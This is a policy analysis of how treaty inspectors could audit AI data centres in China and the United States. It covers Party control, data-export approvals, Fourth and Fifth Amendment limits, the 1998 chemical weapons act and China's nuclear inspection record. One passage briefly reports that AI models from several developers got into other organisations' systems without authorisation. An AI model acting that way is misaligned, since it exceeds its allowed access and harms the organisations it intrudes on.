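The Communist Party's constitution calls for a Party organisation in any workplace with at least three Party members, and the Company Law obliges companies to support that organisation's activities. In a private company, the Party committee promotes Party policy and monitors legal compliance, but it has no formal vote on business decisions. In a state-owned company, Party rules require the committee to discuss major decisions before the board makes them, and the same person usually serves as Party secretary and chairman. Admitting foreign inspectors would surely count as a major decision, so at state-owned China Telecom the committee would in effect settle the matter before the directors met.

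Even a Party committee without a vote gives Beijing a group of people inside the company who answer to Party discipline. If Beijing wanted an inspection to succeed, they could collect records and report managers who stalled. They could also help hide things from inspectors.

A golden share is a small state shareholding that carries special rights, such as a board seat or a veto. In 2021 a company backed by China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. In 2023 an entity linked to the same regulator took 1 percent of an Alibaba media subsidiary in Guangzhou. The state has mostly used golden shares in news and video businesses, where it is concerned about content. The Guangzhou stake gives the state no formal say over the records of Alibaba's cloud division. At DeepSeek,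 Liang Wenfeng can outvote the state-backed fund that kept its voting rights.

Full ownership is the most direct form of control. The Party's Organisation Department chooses the top executives of the three state telecoms groups. If a chairman refused to admit inspectors Beijing had approved, the Party could replace the chairman. With a private company, officials would have to rely on licences, investigations or pressure on the founder. These can be just as effective. In 2026, Beijing forced the AI start-up Manus to abandon its sale to Meta, a case that Rong says prompted the new export controls.

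### A request for training logs at Alibaba Cloud

Suppose an inspector from a treaty body visits an Alibaba Cloud data centre in Hebei province and asks to take away the logs of every job that used more than 1,000 chips in March. China has signed the treaty but has not yet passed a law to carry it out. Each log entry contains the customer's name, the account of the engineer who started the job, the start and finish times, the number of chips and the software settings.

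Alibaba Cloud's lawyers would probably first check who the customers were. If a ministry or a military supplier ran one of the jobs, the entry for that job could contain a state secret or a work secret. The lawyers would need clearance from that customer and from the secrecy authorities, and would set the entry aside until they had it. They would also have to check their contracts with private customers, who may regard the size and timing of their training runs as trade secrets.

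Alibaba Cloud would then have to decide whether the inspector belongs to a foreign law enforcement body. If so, none of the entries could go to the inspector without approval under the Data Security Law, and the engineers' account names would also need approval under the Personal Information Protection Law. Neither law names the authority that grants approval, so the company would probably ask its regulator, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. That ministry would be wise to consult the justice and state security ministries before answering.

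If the inspector is not a law enforcement agency, the ordinary rules on data exports apply. Most companies need to take formal steps only when they export data on at least 100,000 people, so a few thousand account names would not require them unless the state had designated the data centre as critical infrastructure. But if an authority had labelled the logs important data, the Cyberspace Administration would have to assess the transfer. Its rules allow five working days to check that the application is complete, seven to accept it and 45 to assess it, a total of 57 working days, or more than 11 weeks. Officials can extend the assessment period.

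The software settings could raise a separate problem, because they may reveal how a cluster of more than 10,000 chips schedules its work. If the Ministry of Commerce treated this scheduling method as restricted technology, Alibaba Cloud would need the letter of intent and then a licence. The technology trade regulations allow 30 working days for the letter and 15 for the licence.

Chemical inspectors can arrive at a factory on 48 hours' notice. An 11-week approval process would defeat the purpose of such a visit, because a company that was cheating could use the time to rewrite its logs or move the work elsewhere. To allow short-notice visits, China would have to authorise whole classes of them in advance, which only the central government could do. Managed access, in which the inspector reads the logs on site and leaves with only a total of chip-hours, would remove most of the export questions,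 though the secrecy laws would still apply.

Alibaba Cloud has reason to ask the government before it talks to foreigners. In late 2021 one of its engineers found a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used software tool, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it. China's industry ministry then suspended Alibaba Cloud from a threat-sharing partnership for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry too.

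### How the approval clauses could speed up inspection

These laws stop Alibaba Cloud from agreeing to foreign inspection on its own, but the state can agree on its behalf through the approval clauses they already contain. Where new legislation is needed, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress can ratify treaties and amend most laws. It usually meets every two months and rarely rejects what the leadership proposes.

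The October controls suggest that officials can move quickly when they want to. DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed their registration by 22 October, six days after the announcement, according to an account affiliated with state television cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). This is weak evidence about inspection, because the registration form covers little more than the parties, the technology, its use and the expected price, and both the companies and the government wanted Chinese models to keep spreading abroad.

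An inspection would reveal more and would involve agencies that gain nothing from it. A trade ministry that wanted the visit could issue its licence within a day, but a security agency could still stop the visit by declaring the logs a state secret. Quick access therefore requires an order from an authority above both agencies.

Approval clauses also let a government avoid openly refusing an application by leaving it unanswered. A company that dislikes inspection can do much the same by submitting incomplete papers or citing the law. Foreign inspectors would see only a delay and would struggle to tell whether the company or the government had caused it.

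If Beijing did order Alibaba Cloud to hand over its logs, the company would have little chance of blocking the order in court. It would have less recourse than it has against the Pentagon, which it can sue in California. Chinese companies do sue officials over fines and permits, and sometimes win. But the Administrative Litigation Law bars courts from hearing suits over acts of state in defence and foreign affairs, and a treaty inspection would closely resemble one. The courts are also under Party leadership. In 2017 Zhou Qiang, then president of the Supreme People's Court, told judges to reject the "erroneous" Western idea of judicial independence.

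### How officials use their discretion

The statutes leave so much to officials' discretion that their wording is a poor guide to what a company would experience. The Cyberspace Administration reported that by March 2025 it had assessed 44 applications to send important data abroad and had rejected seven. Requests from a foreign inspectorate could fare much worse, because these applicants were businesses with commercial reasons to move data, and businesses that expected a refusal may never have applied.

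Officials also steer companies before publishing rules. In July 2026, three months before the draft controls, Chinese authorities discussed limits on overseas access to the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI, according to a Reuters report cited in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company may therefore refuse an inspector because of an undisclosed conversation with officials, even if published law would allow the visit.

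Enforcement can also tighten before the written law does. In March 2023 Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for investors, and detained five of its local staff. State security officers searched offices of the consultancy Capvision soon afterwards. Both raids came before the revised Counter-Espionage Law took effect that July. An engineer deciding whether to answer an inspector's question would probably think of cases like these first and want a superior's written permission.

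## What US law lets a treaty inspector do in a private company

An American company can refuse a foreign inspector without any official's permission. The US government must then persuade a judge to order the visit, and may have to pay the company for any secrets the company loses. The basic protections come from the Constitution, which a treaty cannot override, and Congress and the Senate have added several more.

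### Treaties and the Constitution

Even if an AI treaty promised inspectors access to any site at any time, an American company could still object to an unreasonable search. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), Justice Hugo Black wrote that no agreement with a foreign country could free the government from the Constitution's limits. Clarice Covert had killed her husband, an American air force sergeant, in England in 1953. An agreement with Britain let American military courts try the families of servicemen, and a court-martial convicted her of murder without a jury. The Supreme Court ruled that the military had no power to try her. Only four justices signed Black's opinion, but courts have followed it since.

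A treaty alone might not be enforceable in US courts. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that Texas did not have to obey a judgment of the International Court of Justice, because the treaties behind the judgment were not by themselves enforceable as US law. Congress would probably have to pass an implementing law before a court could order a company to admit inspectors.

An AI inspection law would need to state explicitly which buildings it covers, because judges might read a vague one narrowly. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors used the chemical weapons statute against a woman who had spread irritant chemicals on a romantic rival's car and door handle. The Supreme Court read the statute narrowly and threw out her conviction because Congress had not clearly indicated that it meant the statute to cover such a local crime.

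### When an inspector needs a warrant

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and it protects business premises as well as homes. In 1975 a federal safety inspector asked to look around the working area of a plumbing and electrical firm in Idaho. The firm had come up in the agency's selection process, and nobody had complained about it. The owner, Bill Barlow, refused. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the Supreme Court ruled that the inspector needed a warrant.

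But the Court made the warrant easy to get. Police who want to search a building for evidence of a crime must show probable cause, meaning good reason to believe the evidence is there. A safety inspector needs only an administrative warrant, a court order for a regulatory inspection. The agency can get one by showing that it chose the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria, and it can apply without warning the owner. The OPCW's practice of picking chemical factories by algorithm fits this rule well, and so would a random draw from a list of declared data centres.

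Owners in a few closely regulated industries have less protection against warrantless inspections. *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981) concerned a Wisconsin quarry company that had refused to admit a mine inspector without a warrant. The mine safety law required at least two inspections a year at surface mines and four at underground mines, and it told owners which standards they had to meet. The Court held that regular inspections under clear rules were an adequate substitute for a warrant. Inspectors still could not force their way in. If an owner refused entry, the government had to ask a court for an order, which the owner could oppose.

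In *New York v. Burger* (1987) the Court applied the same reasoning to a Brooklyn junkyard. Police asked the owner for his licence and his register of vehicles. He had neither, and the officers searched the yard and found stolen cars. The Court upheld the warrantless search and set three conditions for such searches. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, warrantless inspections must be necessary to that regulation, and the law must tell owners what to expect and limit the inspectors' discretion.

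*Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) kept the exception for closely regulated industries narrow. The city required hotels to show their guest registers to police on demand, and a hotelier who refused could be jailed for up to six months. The Court struck down the rule because hoteliers had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced punishment. The majority said the Court had recognized only four closely regulated industries: alcohol, firearms, mining and junkyards. It declined to add hotels, partly because they posed no clear and significant risk to the public. *Patel* matters for records audits as well as site visits, since the police wanted only to read a register.

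### Whether AI data centres are closely regulated

AI data centres are almost certainly not a "closely regulated" industry at present. No federal statute requires their owners to hold a licence or undergo regular inspections. California passed a law in 2025 that makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not provide for inspectors to check them.

The US government has nonetheless intervened in the AI industry. In June 2026 it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market until the company had strengthened their security, according to Fortune (2026). The Center for American Progress, a think tank, called this use of export controls unprecedented. In August the administration completed a voluntary framework for the most capable models but declined to publish it. Chris McGuire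 of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

*Burger* requires a law that gives owners notice of what inspections to expect. An unpublished voluntary framework can hardly do that, even if the government has a lot of power over a company because it can take its product off the market.

A licensing law could change the answer. AI is new, and the four recognised industries had mostly been regulated for decades, but the Court said in *Dewey* that a new industry such as nuclear power could not escape warrantless inspection merely because its regulation was recent. The government also has better evidence of public risk from AI than Los Angeles had about hotels. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its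 models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents during testing.

Such a law would be more likely to be upheld if it covered only the largest training sites. Most data centres host email, shop websites and hospital records, and their owners could fairly compare themselves to the Los Angeles hotel owners.

For a declared site, the new status would save the government little more than the day or two needed to get an administrative warrant. It could matter more for undeclared sites. Burger had no licence, but the police could still search his yard because he was in the regulated business. The operator of a large undeclared AI cluster might be in the same position, if inspectors could establish what the building was.

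### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a two-page accord on AI safety. It describes four layers of review. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team is to check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor is to assess the controls. A committee of independent directors is to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

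The accord is not legally binding. As Mascellino reported, it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump described it as morally binding. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House had announced no way to enforce it. The text leaves room for later legislation, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", as quoted by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump also said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

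In December the White House published deadlines for the six companies to hire their auditors (31 December 2026) and to have minimum internal standards in place (31 January 2027). But there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

A company that broke its promise might still face legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that mislead the public about their practices, and shareholders can sue over false statements that affect a share price. Neither route would give an auditor access to the company. Duball also notes that Trump left the commission off a list of agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

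The accord is modest evidence that American AI companies will accept outside review when they hire the reviewer themselves. It is much weaker evidence that they would accept foreign inspectors, who would report to other governments and whom the companies could not replace. Microsoft and Amazon, which own many of the data centres inspectors would want to visit, have not signed it.

### Trade secrets and physical access

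The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property for public use, and trade secrets can count as property. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on safety data that it had to submit to the Environmental Protection Agency before it could sell its pesticides. It sued when a new law let the agency disclose some of the data and use it to assess rivals' products.

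In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that Monsanto's right to compensation for the government's use of its data depended on what the law had promised when the company submitted it. The statute guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets between 1972 and 1978, so the government might owe compensation for using those submitted in that period. Monsanto had no claim for data submitted before or after, when there was no such guarantee. The Court also refused to stop the government from using the data, leaving Monsanto to seek compensation afterwards.

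An AI inspection law could therefore reduce the government's liability by stating in advance what inspectors may see and who may read their reports. But Monsanto had received permission to sell a dangerous product in exchange for its data, and courts may not accept that exchange for every product. In 2002 a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that would have made tobacco companies disclose their ingredients. According to the lead opinion, the freedom to sell a legal product was not a special benefit for which the state could demand secrets. AI developers could make the same argument against an inspection law.

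Physical access raises a separate property claim. California once let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year, or 360 hours in total. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that this took property from the farm owners because it gave outsiders a right to enter their land. A resident inspector who worked 40 hours a week for 50 weeks would spend 2,000 hours a year inside an AI company, so whole-lab inspection would be more exposed to this claim than an occasional visit.

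The Court protected ordinary inspections. Isolated entries and reasonable searches under the Fourth Amendment do not count as takings. The government may also make access a condition of a permit, licence or registration, as long as the condition is related and proportionate to the risks of the activity. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors fit this exception because a nuclear plant cannot run without a federal licence. AI companies hold no equivalent licence, so Congress would have to create one or make access a condition of some other benefit.

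A successful claim under either ruling would usually make inspection more expensive but not prevent it. The amount owed could be small if an inspector only spent a few hours in a server hall, and very large if the inspector leaked a training method that had cost billions of dollars to develop.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998

Congress has already passed one law that lets foreign inspectors into private American companies, the October 1998 act implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Senate had approved the convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions. Under the act's current text, in govinfo's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, US officials must first ask the owner or manager to agree to an inspection, and that person may refuse "for any reason or no reason".

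The government can then ask a judge for an administrative warrant. Its affidavit must show, among other things, that the convention is in force, that the site must report data, that the OPCW selected the site under the agreed procedures, and what the inspectors will search. If the affidavit is complete, the judge "shall promptly issue" the warrant. The owner normally takes no part in the hearing.

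A challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant if the owner refuses. The judge must find probable cause, and the government must give the judge the evidence the accusing state supplied. The warrant requirement was one of the Senate's conditions, and it probably goes further than the Constitution requires. *Barlow's* allows an administrative warrant based on specific evidence of a violation, even if that evidence would not satisfy a judge in a criminal case.

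Inspectors may examine records, processes and equipment that bear on compliance. They may not see financial, pricing, personnel, research or patent data, or most sales data, unless the convention requires it. In an AI company, research data would include much of what a records audit is meant to examine, so the audit would be nearly useless if Congress copied this list.

Another Senate condition bars samples from leaving the country for analysis. It was meant to keep foreign laboratories from learning American companies' chemical formulas. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a ban on sending model weights or training records abroad, which would rule out re-running sample jobs at a trusted data centre in another country.

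The Act also limits visits to plants that handle the less dangerous classes of chemical. The judge must be satisfied that an inspection will not take the national total above 20 in a calendar year. If an AI law had the same cap and 300 data centres had to make declarations, random selection would give each a 6.7 percent chance of a visit in any year. Even if every visit exposed every violation, that is far below the 44 percent chance of detection needed to deter a cheat in the earlier bargaining example. With only 40 declared sites, the chance would be 50 percent, so a cap would do little harm if the treaty covered only the largest clusters.

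Congress took particular care to address companies' fears of leaks and of other regulators. An FBI agent accompanies each inspection team, but staff of the environmental and workplace safety agencies are not allowed to. A company can also sue the United States if an inspector takes or reveals its secrets. Under the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*, as published by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, the company must first make a plausible case that it lost proprietary information because of the inspection. The government must then disprove the claim, and it cannot rely on sovereign immunity. If the government has to pay, it must impose sanctions for at least ten years on the inspector responsible and on any foreign company that knowingly encouraged the leak.

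These remedies might be less useful to AI companies than to chemical companies. The court must consider whether the same technology emerged elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection. Rival AI developers often reach similar methods within months, so it would be hard to show that a competitor had learned a method from an inspector.

Another provision bars the government from requiring a company to waive constitutional rights under the convention in return for a federal contract or benefit. If Congress repeated this for AI, officials could not make Amazon give up its right to demand a warrant as a condition of Pentagon cloud work. However, according to govinfo, a facility agreement can replace the standard procedures, so an AI company could use one to settle in advance which rooms and logs inspectors would see.

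### The government's power to refuse

The 1998 Act lets the President refuse any inspection in the United States that may threaten national security. The convention gives member states no such general right. It does require them, during a challenge inspection, to allow as much access as their constitutional rules on searches and property permit, so its drafters had anticipated the American warrant requirement.

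The United States negotiated a similar exclusion for nuclear inspection. Its Additional Protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in force since 2009, gives inspectors wider access to information and sites than the older safeguards agreement. But the US government may exclude any activity that it decides has "direct national security significance", and the places and information associated with that activity. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, the United States had no duty to accept such inspections, which helps explain why other countries agreed to these terms.

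Applied to AI, the same words could exclude many facilities from inspection. A building where Pentagon and commercial cloud jobs share a network could count as a location associated with national security. Cloud companies would have some influence over this because they decide where to put their military customers. A firm that disliked inspection could mix military and commercial work and leave the President to refuse access.

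### A refusal at a Texas data centre

Suppose the United States has joined an AI treaty and Congress has passed a law modelled on the 1998 Act. The owner of a private US data centre has declared 60,000 chips. Four inspectors arrive with their American escorts and ask to check serial numbers, power records and last month's job logs, but the owner refuses without giving a reason.

If the owner of a company refuses an inspection and the government has no warrant, the inspectors cannot enter, and the owner has probably not broken the law. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 makes it an offence to refuse an inspection that the Act authorises, but it also gives the owner the right to withhold consent. The sensible reading is that refusal becomes an offence only once the government has a warrant.

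The escorts then tell the owner that they will apply for a warrant, and government lawyers take an affidavit to a federal magistrate judge. The affidavit shows that the treaty is in force, that the site is on the declared list and that the treaty body picked it at random. The judge has little to decide and signs the warrant on Tuesday. On Wednesday the inspectors return with the warrant, which lists what they may examine and when they must leave.

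If the owner still refuses, the judge can punish the refusal as contempt of court. The 1998 Act originally set civil penalties of up to $25,000 a day, too little to deter an owner whose site earns $2.88 million a day at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. A knowing violation can also bring up to a year in prison, which is a more serious threat to a manager.

The owner's better option is to admit the inspectors and contest particular requests. The warrant covers the owner's logs, but the Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids cloud companies from disclosing the contents of what customers store with them. Inspectors would need a separate legal basis to read a customer's training data, much as inspectors in China would need official approval. The company might also need an export licence before showing the inspectors controlled technology. Engineers may decline to answer questions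 that could incriminate them personally, but the company has no such right.

The owner could also challenge the law as unconstitutional. In 1998, Congress expected such suits and included a section on expedited judicial review. In the bargaining example, a company had a 40 percent chance of blocking an inspection in court. The chance would probably be far lower for a declared site under a law like this one, because the procedure closely follows *Barlow's*. The owner would gain two days, or longer if a court suspended the warrant while considering the challenge. That may be enough time to alter a log but not to move 60,000 chips unnoticed.

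The case is different if China alleges that somebody is hiding 20,000 chips in an undeclared warehouse outside Lubbock. Under the 1998 model, a judge would need probable cause to issue a warrant. China's evidence might come from a spy or an intercepted message, and China might not want to reveal that source to an American court. Without the evidence, the judge could refuse the warrant, and the United States would have to explain to its treaty partners why nobody had inspected the warehouse.

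### Which limits Congress could change

| Limit on inspectors | Where it comes from | Whether the US government could relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant for a routine visit if the owner refuses | Fourth Amendment | Only if the industry became closely regulated |
| Criminal warrant for a challenge inspection | Senate condition and 1998 Act | Probably, down to an administrative warrant |
| Compensation for lost secrets or lasting access | Fifth Amendment | Partly, through clear rules in advance or a licence |
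| No samples sent abroad | Senate condition and 1998 Act | Yes |
| No waiver of rights in return for contracts or benefits | 1998 Act | Yes |
| President's power to refuse an inspection | 1998 Act | Yes |
| Exclusion of national security activities | Terms agreed with the IAEA | Yes, by agreeing different terms |

The Constitution would do little to stop a scheduled visit to a declared data centre. The owner could demand a warrant, but a well-drafted law would make getting one almost automatic. Inspectors could also audit records, though Congress would have to allow access to research data and decide what happens to customers' files.

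Whole-lab inspection is much harder to authorize with a warrant. A warrant has to state what the inspectors will search and when they will leave, whereas resident inspectors would read a company's messages and code every day. Congress would need to make access a condition of a licence or get companies to agree to it, perhaps by paying them. Both seem feasible, but the courts would have to uphold the licensing requirement against a challenge from well-funded companies. The Constitution is most likely to block an inspection entirely when the site is undeclared and there is little evidence to justify a search.

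Under US law, the government has the strongest power to refuse an inspection. The President can cancel a visit without asking a court, whereas a company that refuses one can expect a judge to overrule it within days. If the United States insisted on keeping this presidential power in an AI treaty, China could reasonably demand the same, and the Chinese government would then decide which of Alibaba's data centres were too sensitive to inspect.

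## China's record on nuclear inspection and transparency

Between 1994 and 1996, China's government bargained at length over when foreign inspectors may enter its territory. This was part of the Geneva talks that produced the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a review of the Chinese side of the talks, describes them as the first important multilateral disarmament negotiations in which China took part from beginning to end. Because nuclear test sites belong to armed forces, the talks provide a good deal of evidence about the Chinese state but almost none about Chinese companies.

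### What China objected to in the test-ban talks

Earthquakes and mining blasts can look like small nuclear explosions on a seismograph. The negotiators therefore planned a worldwide network of 321 monitoring stations and allowed for challenge inspections, in which inspectors would visit a site if the network detected something suspicious. They dropped routine inspections as unnecessary, so they argued only about challenge inspections.

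Johnson's *Unfinished Business* (2009) gives the fullest account of that argument. China's delegation, led by Ambassador Sha Zukang, feared that other countries would use inspections to spy on China and interfere in its affairs. Together with India, Israel and Pakistan, it wanted inspection to be a last resort after compulsory consultations had failed. China proposed up to three days of consultation, then up to three weeks to consider and prepare for an inspection.

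Such a delay would have destroyed evidence. Underground explosions can leak xenon-133, a radioactive gas that loses half its activity every 5.2 days. About 40 percent of the activity remains after a week, but only 4 percent after 24 days.

China also objected to inspections based on a member's own intelligence, including satellite images. The United States wanted any member to be able to request an inspection on those grounds, and American diplomats pointed to Iraq, whose secret nuclear programme had escaped international inspectors until 1991. China replied that national intelligence was "inherently selective, arbitrary and subjective", and Sha complained of a country that had appointed itself the world's police. Many developing countries shared the concern, since few of them had spy satellites.

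China and Pakistan both said they had been victims of false American intelligence. The best-known Chinese case is the *Yinhe*, a state-owned container ship that the United States accused in 1993 of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran, including thiodiglycol. China agreed to a search in a Saudi port, with American advisers present, and the searchers found none of the chemicals. Beijing has cited the case ever since. It is also an example of a state-owned company's ship being inspected by foreigners because the government decided to allow it.

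China proposed that the treaty organisation have its own satellites, along with about 60 ground sensors to detect the electromagnetic pulse of an explosion, so it did not oppose monitoring in general. The proposal would have given every member the same information. Most delegations thought the satellites far too expensive, and experts doubted that the sensors could distinguish a bomb from lightning, so the network includes neither.

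Some of these positions may have been tactical. ACRONYM's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995) reported that many negotiators suspected China of stalling until the 1996 American elections, hoping a new administration would abandon the treaty. China was also demanding an exemption for "peaceful" nuclear explosions, such as blasting for construction. In *The CTBT and the 1997 NPT PrepCom*, written during the talks, Johnson (1996) suggested that China might have made this demand so that it could conspicuously drop it and look flexible while conceding less on inspections. If so, China's resistance to inspections was more than a delaying tactic.

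### The vote before an inspection

The last big dispute was over how to authorise an inspection. The United States, Britain and France first wanted each inspection to go ahead unless the treaty's Executive Council, made up of 51 member states, voted to stop it. China wanted the council to approve each one by a two-thirds majority, or 34 votes. The chair of the talks, the Dutch diplomat Jaap Ramaker, proposed a simple majority of 26, and Sha announced that China could not sign a treaty on those terms.

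Sha insisted on negotiating directly with the Americans, and they settled on 30 votes, halfway between 26 and 34. According to Johnson, this was the only substantive change to the final draft.

Those few votes mattered because the treaty gives ten seats to North America and Western Europe and seven to Eastern Europe, and China feared that the United States and its allies would outvote it. The last column of the table shows how many more votes an inspection would need from the 34 members in Africa, Asia, the Pacific, Latin America and the Middle East if all 17 members from the other regions voted for it.

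| Rule | Votes needed | Members needed to block | Votes needed from other regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority (the chair's draft) | 26 | 26 | 9 |
| Compromise | 30 | 22 | 13 |
| Two thirds (China's demand) | 34 | 18 | 17 |

Only votes in favour count, so abstaining helps block an inspection. Under China's proposed rule, the United States would have needed half of the other regions' members even if all of Europe had supported it. The compromise made inspections harder to obtain but did not give China anything close to a veto.

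China conceded more on its other demands. An inspection request may rest on data from the monitoring network, on a country's own technical intelligence, or on both. The intelligence must be consistent with international law, which negotiators took to exclude espionage. The council has 96 hours to decide, and inspectors must reach the site within a week of the request. *Article IV*, a US government commentary published by the Federation of American Scientists, explains that the accused country has up to 72 hours to give its side while the council deliberates. China and other countries wanted a compulsory consultation first but did not get one. In return, an inspected country may protect sensitive sites unrelated to nuclear testing.

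Other governments also tried to limit access. Russia proposed in May 1996 that an inspected country should have wide powers to keep inspectors out of sensitive areas. American officials objected that a violator could declare the scene of the violation sensitive. Israel, worried about its nuclear site at Dimona, wanted the right to exempt facilities altogether. In 1991, the United States abandoned its "anytime, anywhere" demand in the chemical weapons talks and proposed a much slower procedure. Most American allies opposed that proposal, while China, India, Iran and Pakistan gave it guarded approval.

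### Signed but not ratified

The UN General Assembly approved the test-ban treaty by 158 votes to 3 in September 1996, and China signed it that month. *China and the CTBT Negotiations* describes the government as not entirely satisfied with the text but convinced it was the best result available. Beijing also wanted a peaceful international environment in which to develop its economy.

Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, which the US Senate voted down in 1999. Russia ratified it but revoked its ratification in November 2023, according to NTI's *CTBTO Preparatory Commission*. The treaty takes effect only when all 44 listed countries with nuclear capabilities have ratified it. During the talks, China insisted that every country able to test must join first, and Britain and Russia took a similar position. This requirement has indefinitely postponed the inspections that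 China had worked hard to restrict, so nobody can request one at China's test site at Lop Nur or at the American site in Nevada.

The monitoring network operates anyway, and China hosts part of it. The treaty organisation (CTBTO) reported that its head, Robert Floyd, toured China's national data centre and several monitoring stations on his first visit to the country. China thus accepts permanent instruments that send data abroad, although Chinese staff operate the stations.

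The lack of inspections has become a practical problem. The US government alleges that China set off a nuclear explosion of about 10 tons at Lop Nur in June 2020, which China denies. Floyd has said the network can reliably detect explosions of about 500 tons or more, 50 times that size. In 2026, American scientists blew up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn how to recognise a nuclear test muffled by a large underground cavity (Trevithick 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*).

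An on-site inspection soon after the event might have settled whether China tested. Without one, the charge rests on the kind of national intelligence that China refused to trust in Geneva. China's failure to ratify is not evidence that it tested, since the United States has not ratified either.

### Safeguards at civilian nuclear sites

China has been more open about its civilian nuclear industry. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections but exempts the five it recognises as nuclear-weapon states. All five have nonetheless volunteered some civilian sites for inspection. China's agreement took effect in 1989. The government lists eligible facilities and can change the list, and the agency chooses which ones to inspect. The agency has chosen a power reactor at Qinshan, a research reactor near Beijing and a uranium enrichment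 plant in Shaanxi province.

State-owned companies run the reactor at Qinshan and the enrichment plant, and there is no public record of either company turning inspectors away. This fits the prediction that a state-owned firm will admit inspectors once its government has agreed, but the test is easy because Beijing chose which sites to open to inspection, and neither reveals anything about its weapons. The United States has listed a few hundred facilities, far more than China, but the IAEA inspects only a handful of them.

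The enrichment plant is the most instructive of the three. China built it with centrifuges that Russia supplied on the understanding that the plant would be under IAEA safeguards. China thus accepted inspectors at a sensitive industrial site in return for foreign technology. A country that supplies advanced AI chips could seek a similar deal.

China also signed an Additional Protocol with the IAEA in 1998, and in 2002 it became the first of the five nuclear-weapon states to have one in force. China's protocol covers much less of its domestic nuclear industry than the American protocol does, even allowing for the US national security exclusion. It mainly obliges China to report its nuclear trade and cooperation with countries without nuclear weapons. These reports help the IAEA detect secret programmes elsewhere but add little to its access inside China.

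China's voluntary reporting has been less reliable. In 1997, China and eight other countries agreed to publish how much civilian plutonium they held. In its last report, China declared 40.9 kilograms as of the end of 2016, enough for five bombs under the IAEA's assumption that a first bomb takes about 8 kilograms. China has since worked on larger reprocessing plants and on fast reactors, which could produce far more plutonium. It stopped reporting just as other countries had more reason to want the figures, and Beijing has not fully explained why.

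Inspections under the 1989 agreement continued after the plutonium reports lapsed. One case is thin evidence, but it suggests that an AI agreement should require parties to declare chips and data centres.

### The dispute over three-way arms control

Until February 2026 the United States and Russia limited their long-range nuclear weapons under the New START treaty, which allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. China was never a party. The first Trump administration invited China to begin a strategic dialogue in December 2019 and to join American and Russian negotiators in Vienna in June 2020. China did not attend the Vienna talks, and the American envoy published a photograph of empty chairs behind Chinese flags. A month later a senior Chinese diplomat said that China would gladly take part if the United States first cut its arsenal to China's level.

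China and the United States held one meeting on nuclear arms control, in November 2023. China announced in July 2024 that it was suspending the talks. It cited American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). This suggests that talks on AI inspection could also end over a dispute unrelated to AI.

Meanwhile, the United States and Russia were giving up inspections of their own. The pandemic halted New START inspections in March 2020. Russia refused to resume them in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The United States left the Open Skies agreement on surveillance flights in 2020, and Russia followed in 2021. New START expired in February 2026, after President Trump turned down President Putin's offer to keep to its main limits while the two sides worked out a replacement (Arms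 Control Association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, 2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio called instead for a new era of arms control that would include China.

On 19 November 2026 Xi Jinping, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They did not set out any steps towards limiting their arsenals, and no negotiations had begun by early December. But the Arms Control Association noticed that Xi's published remarks did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

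Trump had told Fox News that morning that the Chinese would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. The last total Washington published was 3,748 warheads, in September 2023. A cut of 2,000 would leave about 1,750, nearly three times China's estimated arsenal. If Trump reported the offer accurately, Beijing no longer demands equality before it stops building.

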